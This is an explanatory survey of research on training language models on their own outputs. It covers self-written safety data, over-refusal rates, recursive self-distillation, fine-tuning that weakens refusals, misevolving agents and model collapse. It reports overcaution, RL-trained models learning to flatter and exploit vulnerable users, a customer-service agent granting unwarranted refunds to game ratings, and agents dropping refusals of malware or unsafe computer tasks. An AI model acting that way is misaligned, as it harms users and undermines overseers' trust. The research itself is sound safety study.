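$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+).$$

The first term comes from excluding unsafe answers and is unavoidable. It is about 1.6 if a fifth of the answers pass. The second term is zero only when the training data match the model's own safe answers. Using a teacher's answers increases it, and so does the instruction to refuse, because it changes which refusals the model writes. Self-written data are therefore better only if that distortion is smaller than the mismatch with the teacher.

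Measurements suggest that a model's own answers are usually probable under that model. Qwen3-1.7B gave a typical token in its own safety data a probability of about 65%, compared with 14% for a token in STAR-1. These figures are the inverses of the perplexities that Lee, Park and colleagues report, 1.55 and 7.35. Training on the self-written data therefore leaves much less to change in the model.

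In one test, the researchers left out the instruction and sampled five answers to each request, keeping the request only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's error rate rose slightly, from 19.6% to 21.3%. A request that the model handles safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing this filter, while one that it handles safely half the time has a 3% chance. The filter therefore keeps mostly requests that the model already handled reliably. Refusals on easy requests don't help with hard ones, and the instruction is meant to supply the missing hard examples.

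Generating fresh data during training mattered less here than in *Retaining by Doing*. On Qwen3-0.6B, a fully on-policy version of the method reached an error rate of 28.9% and a reasoning score of 45.7%, only slightly better than the 29.7% and 44.0% from data generated once, and it took about twelve times as long. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward matched the on-policy version's reasoning score but left the error rate at 37.0%. Evidently, on-policy training doesn't teach refusals well just because the model writes the data.

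*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) later applied the same idea to disguised requests. A frozen copy of the model receives the plain request, which it normally refuses, while the model in training receives a version altered to get past its safeguards. Training moves that model's predictions towards those of the frozen copy. To limit how far ordinary behaviour drifts, training also uses a separate set of harmless requests, which both models receive in the same wording.

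### The cost of too many refusals

Safety data that a model writes itself can also work too well. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) adapted the ThinkSafe method to the narrower goal of making Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. At the first attempt, 19.88% of the harmful requests produced no acceptable refusal. Dropping those requests would probably have removed the hardest examples, so the researchers tried again with firmer instructions until only 0.20% still lacked an acceptable refusal.

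Training on these refusals raised the refusal rate on the political requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also cut unsafe replies on three general tests from 26.26% to 0.14%, although none of the training requests came from those tests. But the model now refused 74% of a set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (185 of 250), up from 2%, even though it had written every training refusal in its own words.

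This problem is called over-refusal, and the usual remedy is to mix in ordinary answers to harmless requests. López-Ávila and colleagues compared two versions of such a mixture with almost the same 5,000 requests. One used the SafeChain answers. In the other, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and a classifier confirmed that it had not refused. Over-refusal was 15.20% with the outside answers and 5.20% with the model's own, though the model's own answers also led to modestly more unsafe replies. With a different set of refusals in the mixture, over-refusal was 25.20% and 4.40%, respectively.

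Nobody had checked the outside answers in the same way as the model's own, so some of the benefit may come from removing accidental refusals from the data rather than from the source of the answers. Chance may also have affected the results. When the researchers repeated three training runs with a different random seed, over-refusal changed by as much as eight points, which makes the 21-point difference considerably more convincing than the 10-point one.

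After longer training, a model trained on both its own refusals and its own verified answers had an over-refusal rate of only 3.0%, averaged over two seeds. But it still gave unsafe replies to 20.6% of the general harmful requests, not far below its starting rate of 26.3%. Mixtures with outside answers ended at about 19%, so the problem was not specific to self-written text. In all of these mixtures, training on harmless requests kept the model close to its original predictions, which also preserved much of its original tendency to comply with harmful requests.

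Closely matched examples gave a better tradeoff between reducing over-refusal and preserving intended refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of requests about the same event or institution, one asking for information and the other for persuasion. Including Qwen's own answers to the informational requests in its training data cut over-refusal on new requests of that kind from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusal of the persuasive requests fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

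Another approach replaces blunt refusals with safe answers that are more useful. In *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the model restates a sensitive request in terms of the legitimate need that may lie behind it, then revises its original answer to meet that need. It trains on the revision if a judge model finds it more helpful. Most of the seven models became more helpful without becoming less safe, and their own revisions were competitive with those of a much larger teacher. Mistral 7B was the exception. Because Mistral mostly repeated itself, the judge preferred its original answers in 55.2% of cases on one test and its revisions in 22.9%, even before any training.

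### A safety buffer in reinforcement learning

In the studies described so far, researchers tried to make models safer, or at least to leave them unchanged. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied what happens when the reward sometimes favours harm. They used on-policy reinforcement learning to train each of 11 safety-trained models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings. Another language model played the users and rated how satisfied they would be with each reply.

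Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that pleased them even when following the advice would hurt them. The rest wanted sound advice. In the first setting, Therapy Talk, the model was a therapy chatbot for people with continuing problems such as heavy drinking, and its notes explicitly identified which users were easily influenced. In Action Advice, it was a general assistant for users who were thinking about doing something risky for the first time, and only the way gameable users wrote showed that they wanted approval. In the third setting, users asked about politics, and the model could please gameable users by echoing their views. The model never had to cause harm to please a gameable user, because a warm and attentive reply could also do so.

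A second model rated how strongly each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. The researchers compared these ratings for the two kinds of user and recorded the largest gap during training. A large gap means the model has learned to single out the people it can exploit. This differs from failing to refuse, though both go against safety training.

Larger models were safer in one setting and less safe in the other two. The rank correlation between a model's size and its gap was −0.84 in Therapy Talk, +0.81 in Action Advice and +0.72 in the political setting. (A correlation of +1 means that the gap always grew with size, and −1 that it always shrank.) The first two settings are similar, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to find out what made the difference. Describing the assistant as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size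 and harm. The correlation came close to the Therapy Talk result only after they also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to be better both at responding to explicit signs that someone needs care and at noticing subtle signs that someone wants flattery.

To find out where the protection in Therapy Talk comes from, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two base models of 7 billion parameters in the same way. Both developed gaps like those of the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The protection therefore came from safety training, not size alone. The proposed mechanism is low coverage, since safety training makes harmful replies too rare for the reward to reinforce. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a safety buffer. Two base models in one setting are weak evidence for a general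 rule, but the result fits the theory well.

The buffer's strength is hard to judge in advance. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero. The 4-billion-parameter model's gap stayed at zero for half of its training, then rose sharply and finished above those of the two smallest models. Among the standard safety benchmarks, only a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, predicted the results, and it did so clearly only in Action Advice.

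Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that off-policy training bypasses the buffer. This is plausible, but they did not run any off-policy training to test it. They contrast their method with an earlier study that used versions of the same settings, but that study also trained models on their own replies. It selected the best- and worst-rated replies from a large pool, which gave a rare harmful reply a better chance of entering the data. The contrast is therefore between weak and strong selection. It suggests that a buffer that depends on low coverage can fail even when the model wrote all the training data.

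### Where the protection ends

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang compared the two kinds of training directly in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026), and their results are much less reassuring. They trained models over many rounds on replies the models had generated themselves, all of them safe at the start. On a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, off-policy training raised Qwen3-14B's rate of compliance from 31% to as much as 97%. On-policy training, which uses the model's current replies, raised it to 73%. That increase is smaller, as the other experiments would suggest, but still more than half the size of the off-policy increase.

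The effect of off-policy training on compliance grew steadily with the size of the Qwen3 model. The smallest model became slightly less compliant, while the 32-billion-parameter version's compliance rose by 64 points. The test didn't include on-policy training, so it is unclear whether larger models are also more vulnerable to it.

No filter selected harmful replies, so the odds calculation for repeated selection does not explain the result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tentatively attribute it to the shallowness of safety training. They found that the trained model differed from the original mainly in the first few tokens of its replies, which determine whether it refuses. A small shift in those tokens in one round carries into the next and can grow until the model no longer opens with a refusal. Training that pushed those first tokens towards refusing did not have this effect.

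On-policy training keeps each step close to the current model, but after many steps the model may be far from the original, and the method does not correct this drift. Checking the data at the outset would not have revealed the problem, because every reply in the first round was safe.

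## Can self-training weaken refusals when nobody intends it?

Early evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama-2-7B, on everyday requests with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies for harm from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised the share of replies with the worst rating from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, another general dataset, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. Teaching Llama to answer questions about images raised its share from zero to 18.8%. Deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples weakened refusals far more.

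The training answers came from outside the models, so this was not self-training. Qi and colleagues put the same instructions before each conversation in both tests, so a change of prompt cannot explain the results. They suggested that the models were forgetting their safety training, or that becoming more helpful had made them less harmless.

Refusals seem to be unusually easy to damage in this way. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026) found that, in both model families tested, a small amount of harmless fine-tuning hurt safety far more than it hurt two other abilities the models had acquired through training.

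This would fit the earlier evidence that a model can recognize a harmful request and answer it anyway, since training may disrupt the link between recognizing a request as harmful and refusing it without changing what the model knows.

### Measuring the loss against a real goal

People fine-tune a model to improve it at a task, and they usually keep the version that performs best. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety studies should test that version too. Otherwise, arbitrary training choices can determine how much safety the model appears to lose.

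They trained four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions. After each of five passes through the data, they measured accuracy on the task and gave the model 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes and less common after that. Accuracy was usually highest at the end, so a practitioner would probably choose the final version. By then, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. Qwen3-4B, which had originally given harmful replies to 27% of the requests, had become safer on most tasks, and only the smallest model was less safe on average.

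Qi and colleagues trained for a single pass in their main experiments, and the safety losses that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found were near their peak after one pass. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, though, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. They don't know why safety recovered.

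Some of the apparent weakening of refusals was measurement error. Two of the tasks called for an answer of one letter or word, and models trained on them sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word too. Answering "C" to a request for help with a crime is neither a refusal nor help, but the automatic judge labelled many such replies unsafe. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate version of Qwen3-8B had a harmful-reply rate of 35.8%, up from 6.8%, but much of that increase may come from these replies.

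The choice of test requests also mattered. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. In the 2023 experiments, safety had also fallen consistently more for some topics, such as fraud and political campaigning, than for others. A single percentage therefore depends partly on the mix of topics in the test.

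### Models trained on tasks they invent

Shao and colleagues looked for similar losses in systems that improve themselves. They call it "misevolution" when such a system changes in a harmful way that nobody intended. Their most detailed results come from four models trained with Absolute Zero, the self-play method based on programming problems. The models started from the general and coding versions of Qwen2.5, each at 7 and 14 billion parameters.

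Before and after self-play, the researchers tested the models on three general collections of harmful requests. They also gave the coding models 160 requests for malicious software from the RedCode-Gen test. The first three columns of the table give the percentage of replies judged safe, and the last gives the percentage of requests refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
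|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| General, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 comparisons show a decline. Some of the smaller declines could be chance, since HarmBench has only 400 requests and a difference of 4.5 points is within the usual sampling error. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions cannot explain its declines of six to nine points. The study tested only one trained model of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

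The steep falls in the last column show that the coding models had almost stopped declining, but they don't measure how often the models produced malicious software that worked. A reply counted as a refusal only if the model clearly declined and wrote no code, so irrelevant or broken code did not count.

Shao and colleagues ran self-play on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and repeated HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe replies trended downward, and they describe the loss as gradual and cumulative. They report no late recovery like the one in the fine-tuning experiments. The models also improved at useful work. According to figures they cite, the smaller coding model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. The decline therefore meets the requirement that the training serve a real capability goal, although Shao and colleagues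 did not check whether replies to the safety tests remained coherent.

A larger weakness is that the four starting models had not had full safety training. Even before self-play, they gave unsafe replies to roughly a third of the HarmBench requests, and the coding versions refused only about a third of the requests for malicious software. Self-play therefore weakened a partial tendency to refuse, which the safety-buffer experiments suggest may be easier to lose than a thoroughly trained one. The table may overstate what self-play would do to an aligned model.

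One language model in the study, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, did start with full safety training. After training on planning tasks from a system called AgentGen, it also became less safe on a test with 2,000 cases for agents. Shao and colleagues classify this as training on self-generated data, but Llama did not write the data. According to *AgentGen* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote the simulated environments and the tasks, and a conventional planning program found the solutions. GPT-4 worked from varied snippets of text, such as one about adding peanut butter powder to a diet, which led to an environment in which a nutritionist creates a recipe book.

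The AgentGen result is therefore a case of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data from another source. The model became less safe, while its progress score on planning tasks like those it had practised rose only from 79.0 to 81.5. The recursive self-distillation experiment described earlier is better evidence about aligned models trained on their own text. In that experiment, Qwen3-14B became far more compliant after training on its own safe replies.

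### The computer-use agent that stopped refusing

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It learns from its own attempts at practice tasks, which a separate component makes harder as the agent improves. Before this training, the agent refused to insert a frightening picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media. Afterwards, it started editing and saved the result. The trained agent also kept using suspicious websites, which the original agent had avoided.

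On a set of 140 risky cases, the share in which the agent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. For phishing websites, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, but in one other category it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. The category results are rough because each category had few cases, and the percentages suggest that the number of scored cases differed before and after training.

The rate at which an agent completes unsafe tasks depends on its skill as well as its willingness to attempt them, and SEAgent had become much more skilful. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. A second measure, in which GPT-4o judged whether the agent intended to do the unsafe thing, depends less on skill, and it also worsened in most categories. Greater skill does not explain why the agent stopped refusing the video request.

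### Fewer refusals with the same weights

A coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% without retraining. The agent, which used the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B-Instruct, did three rounds of work on 50 software problems and stored notes about strategies that had succeeded. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious software, with the notes in its context. It refused 87, and the number of replies that a judge counted as successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases, the agent neither refused nor fully succeeded.

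The second prompt was also much longer and encouraged the agent to use its past successes, so the notes were not the only difference between the tests. Shao and colleagues did not test the same instruction with unrelated notes, so the content of the memories may have mattered less than the way the prompt presented them. When they told the agent to treat the memories only as reference material and to decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%. Another comparison in the study suggests that refusals are sensitive to wording. Before any memory or other change, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct refused 46.3% of the requests in one experiment and 36.3% in another, presumably because the prompts differed.

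Stored memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's safety held steady until about round 60, then fell sharply. Shortly before the drop, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and offered them even to customers who had only asked about a policy.

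Selection also weakened refusals in an experiment on workflows. An automatic search for the best way to organize Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's work on harmless programming problems produced a workflow in which the model writes three solutions independently and a final step chooses among them. Under this workflow, the model's refusal rate for malicious software requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the final step could choose a more detailed solution even when it was less safe.

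A simple calculation gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The system then refuses only if all three attempts do, which happens with probability

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

That is close to the measured 5.6%. The match is partly luck, because three attempts at the same request are not independent. Still, a selection step designed to improve code can remove most refusals without anyone intending it, as the earlier filter formula predicts.

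### Forgetting, rewards and habits

Changed prompts may explain much of the memory result, but not the decline under Absolute Zero, where the test prompts stayed the same. One possible cause of that decline is that self-play rewards correct solutions but not refusals, so a model may learn to attempt whatever it receives. This would fit the table, where refusals of coding requests fell by about 30 points and general safety scores fell by 3 to 12. The coding test's stricter definition of a refusal could account for part of that difference.

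Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that the 7-billion-parameter coding model produced and found nothing explicitly harmful. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions, using supervised learning without any reward. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. They take this as a sign that optimization pressure may be a main cause.

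The result also shows that the loss does not require a reward. Fine-tuning, which used saved solutions instead of fresh ones, caused a larger loss, as the earlier experiments on forgetting would predict. However, neither method included examples of declining, so both could have taught the model a habit of always attempting the task. One experiment on one model cannot show whether that habit or forgetting caused the loss, and both may have contributed.

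Forgetting may also help explain why training on another model's refusals can make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes three models trained on about 28,000 replies that OpenAI's o1-mini had given to harmful requests in ten languages. On a separate test, Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. The rise for Llama-3-8B was small enough to be chance.

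About a third of o1-mini's replies were careful, partly helpful answers about sensitive subjects rather than simple refusals. Removing these reduced the loss of safety and in some cases reversed it, so they were probably one cause. All three models also became worse at school mathematics and stayed worse after the removal, which suggests more general forgetting. The experiment shows that training examples that each look safe can together weaken a model's safeguards. Because the refusals came from another model, it does not show that self-written refusals would do the same damage.

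### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, a stranger way for harmless-looking data to change a model. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student is a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats. In some cases, it then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned animals.

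Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to the kind of fine-tuning used. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA keeps an original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the size of the addition, and the rank $r$ limits how complex it can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The original experiments on open models had used rank 8, which may be why preferences seemed to transfer for fewer animals.

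The effect also depended heavily on context. One student, trained with an introduction that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same introduction, but in 0.9% when the introduction called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. They did not find it in Llama 3.1. Their explanation may not cover OpenAI's models, which had produced the most consistent results, because those were trained through a service whose fine-tuning method is undisclosed.

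*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed shift in a model's hidden states that pushes its behaviour in one direction. On this account, the instruction to love cats produces such a shift in the teacher, and the student learns to reproduce it. The vector was largely necessary and sufficient for the effect with several LoRA settings, and the account also held when the training data was code or paraphrased text. This mechanism would explain why a trait does not pass between different models, since they represent the same concept differently.

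Later experiments in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) complicate this account. Training only a steering vector on a prompted teacher's data did not reliably pass on the trait. When the researchers created the teacher's preference with a steering vector instead of a prompt, the same method worked better than ordinary LoRA. The data apparently reflected how the preference was produced as well as the preference itself. The two accounts therefore disagree about what the student copies, but both are consistent with the finding that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained.

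In the simplest kind of self-training, the teacher and student are the same model, so any hidden signal would carry the model's existing traits, including its tendency to refuse, and would be more likely to preserve them than to remove them. The risk would be greater if a version with weaker refusals wrote the data, for example one working under a different prompt, because a filter for harmful content would not flag a list of numbers. The animal experiments give little indication of how easily a loss of refusals would pass between models in this way, because a preference for wolves is much simpler than a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

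## What happens to quality and variety over many generations?

Most of the self-training described so far lasted for one round or a few. If each new model learns from text the previous one wrote, small losses can build up over generations and lead to model collapse. Some researchers call collapse inevitable and others call it easy to avoid, partly because they study different training setups and use the term for different things.

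### Early and late collapse

In the best-known account, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model starts to lose the tails of the original data, meaning the things that rarely appear in it. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

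They trace both stages to three kinds of error that compound over generations. The main one, statistical approximation error, arises because each generation learns from a finite sample, which can miss rare things by chance. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data properly, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data.

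To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next generation on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

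The paper measures quality by perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m started at 115, and training on the real articles lowered its perplexity to 34. Later generations did worse. In one setting, they trained on none of the original data. The paper describes the loss in this setting as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous, but the chart is clearer and has a scale from 35 to 60. In the other setting, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the chart's scale runs from 32 to 42. Models in this second setting also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

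Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read the curves in an earlier version of the paper as showing that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Starting from 34, that would be a plateau between about 38 and 51, far better than the 115 the model scored before it was trained on any Wikipedia articles.

The text also deteriorated in ways these averages don't show. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a slightly muddled paragraph on church architecture. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Overall, later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned a very high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced.

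The first of these changes may be partly due to how the models generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. This favors probable text, so sampling error was probably not the only cause of the narrowing in this experiment. But every generation started from blocks of real text, which should have kept the models closer to the original data than a fully closed loop would.

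### Chance alone can eliminate a behaviour

A simple calculation isolates the effect of sampling. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's replies show some behaviour. The model writes $M$ replies, with no filter, and the next model copies the proportions exactly. If $K$ of the replies show the behaviour, the new share is $q' = K/M$, with

$$\mathbb{E}[q'] = q, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(q') = \frac{q(1-q)}{M}.$$

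The expected share therefore stays the same however long the process runs. But each individual run wanders, and it can't leave zero or one once it gets there. If no reply in the data shows the behaviour, the next model will never produce it. If every reply does, the next model will never produce anything else. The quantity $q(1-q)$ is zero only at those two points, and its average shrinks every round:

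$$\mathbb{E}[q_n(1-q_n)] = q_0(1-q_0)\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n.$$

Every run therefore ends at zero or one. Since the average over all runs is still $q_0$, a share $q_0$ of them must end at one. A behaviour that starts in 1% of replies disappears in 99% of runs and takes over in the other 1%. With many competing behaviours, one eventually takes over, and each behaviour's chance of doing so equals its starting share. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives this as the limit for language models trained in a fully synthetic loop.

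Unlike the process in the earlier odds calculation, this one does not favour any behaviour, and it can be extremely slow. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the number of rounds before one outcome takes over is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. They conclude that with the amount of text developers use in pretraining, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

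That is reassuring about common behaviours but much less so about rare ones. For two alternatives, a standard approximation from population genetics, where the same mathematics describes the chance loss of genes, puts the expected number of rounds at

$$-2M\,[\,q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)\,].$$

With 1,000 samples per round, an even split takes about 1,400 rounds to resolve. A behaviour that starts at 0.1% takes only about 16, and it nearly always disappears. It can go missing in the very first round, because the chance that 1,000 samples contain no example of it is

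$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

With 10,000 samples, the chance falls to about one in 20,000.

Exact copying makes these losses permanent, but a real language model still gives some probability to replies missing from its latest training data, and similar examples may help preserve them. The 37% is therefore the chance that the data will contain no example of the behaviour, which is higher than the chance that the model will lose it.

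### A bell curve that narrows

Much of the theory of model collapse uses an even simpler model, a bell curve (Gaussian). Each generation draws $M$ samples from the current curve and uses their mean and variance to define the next one. The variance measures the curve's spread, so here it stands for variety.

If $V_n$ is the variance after $n$ rounds, then

$$V_{n+1} = V_n \cdot \frac{X_n}{M-1},$$

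where $X_n$ is a random number from a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. The multiplier averages exactly one, so the average variance never changes. The typical variance does, because repeated multiplication punishes falls more than it rewards equal rises. A 50% fall followed by a 50% rise, for example, leaves 75% of the original. The logarithm of the multiplier averages about $-1/(M-1)$, which gives a typical variance of

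$$V_n \approx V_0\, e^{-n/(M-1)}.$$

With 100 samples per round, a typical run retains about 37% of the original variance after 99 rounds. Runs differ a lot, and about two thirds of them would end up with between 9% and 150%. The average stays at 100% because a few runs have very large variances.

Variety can vanish while the average error grows without limit. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove this in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* for a version of the problem where the mean is already known. The variance almost certainly falls below any positive threshold, but the average squared error in the variance goes to infinity because the error becomes huge in rare runs.

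When the mean is unknown, it wanders too. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the average distance between the fitted curve and the original eventually exceeds any limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the wandering mean causes this, not the lost tails. After 99 rounds of 100 samples each, the mean would typically be about one original standard deviation from where it started.

### Keeping the old data

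In all of these calculations, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data on the internet accumulate instead, so the original human text remains alongside the new text.

The mean of a bell curve shows why this matters. Let each batch add a random error with variance $\sigma^2/M$, and ignore changes in the width of the curve. If each generation learns only from the newest batch, the errors simply add up, and after $n$ rounds the expected squared error is $n\sigma^2/M$. If it learns from all the data so far, the $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so it adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total is

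$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{M} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The benefit of accumulating data could come simply from training on more of it. The middle row of the table shows a test of this, in which the dataset grows at the same pace but contains only new synthetic text. The table gives errors as multiples of the error after one round.

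| Training data | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Growing, but all from the latest model | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Everything so far, including the original | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Growth alone slows the damage, but the error still has no upper limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same three patterns for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. Fully synthetic data can also keep the error bounded, but Xu and colleagues show that the sample has to grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. Doubling it every round, for example, limits the error to twice its first value, but the tenth doubling already requires about a thousand times the original amount of data.

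Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models from scratch, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When they replaced the data in every generation, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When they kept the old data, later models did as well as the first or better. When they replaced the data but made each new synthetic dataset larger, the results again fell in between. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so this experiment shows the value of keeping the original data even when models wrote it. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules behaved similarly over eight generations, except that replacing the data did almost all its damage in the first synthetic generation.

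Images of faces were a partial exception, because the image models' error still rose with accumulated data, although much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories.

### Objections to the accumulation result

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) analyses a similar process and proves that, when data accumulates in equal batches, the error eventually rises in every round towards a limit of no more than about 2.6 times its starting value. This is much better than unlimited growth, but synthetic data can still do some damage even when old data is kept.

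The limit also depends on assumptions about the model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the model that makes the training data most probable and is the principle behind next-token prediction. It proves that, under standard technical assumptions, accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly, even if the original data stays in the training set. It isn't clear how well large neural networks satisfy such assumptions.

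New human data would help further, but researchers disagree about how much is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding small, fixed proportions of real data does not stop collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that for a bell curve, any fixed proportion above zero is enough if each generation trains on all the data accumulated so far. The proof does not require the trainer to know which examples are real.

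These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the proof concerns what happens eventually. Let $\alpha$ be the synthetic share of each new batch. Turgeman and Tirer show that if it is below one half, the mean improves as fast as it would with entirely real data. Above one half, progress slows down. Their equations imply that the squared error then shrinks roughly as

$$t^{-2(1-\alpha)}$$

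after $t$ rounds. With 90% synthetic data, halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds. With 99%, it takes about a thousand trillion times as many, so the guarantee has no practical value. The share of real data may even fall over time, provided it falls slowly. With batches of equal size, a share that shrinks like $1/\log t$ is enough, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ isn't.

### Eight meanings of collapse

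Some disputes about collapse are about what the word means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, many of which the papers never stated explicitly. In three of them, collapse means that a model's average error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. In four others, it means that the output's variety shrinks towards nothing, that rare content disappears, that whole categories vanish or blur together, or that the model starts to produce things the real data would never contain. The eighth is a change in scaling laws, the regular relationship between the amount of training data and a model's performance.

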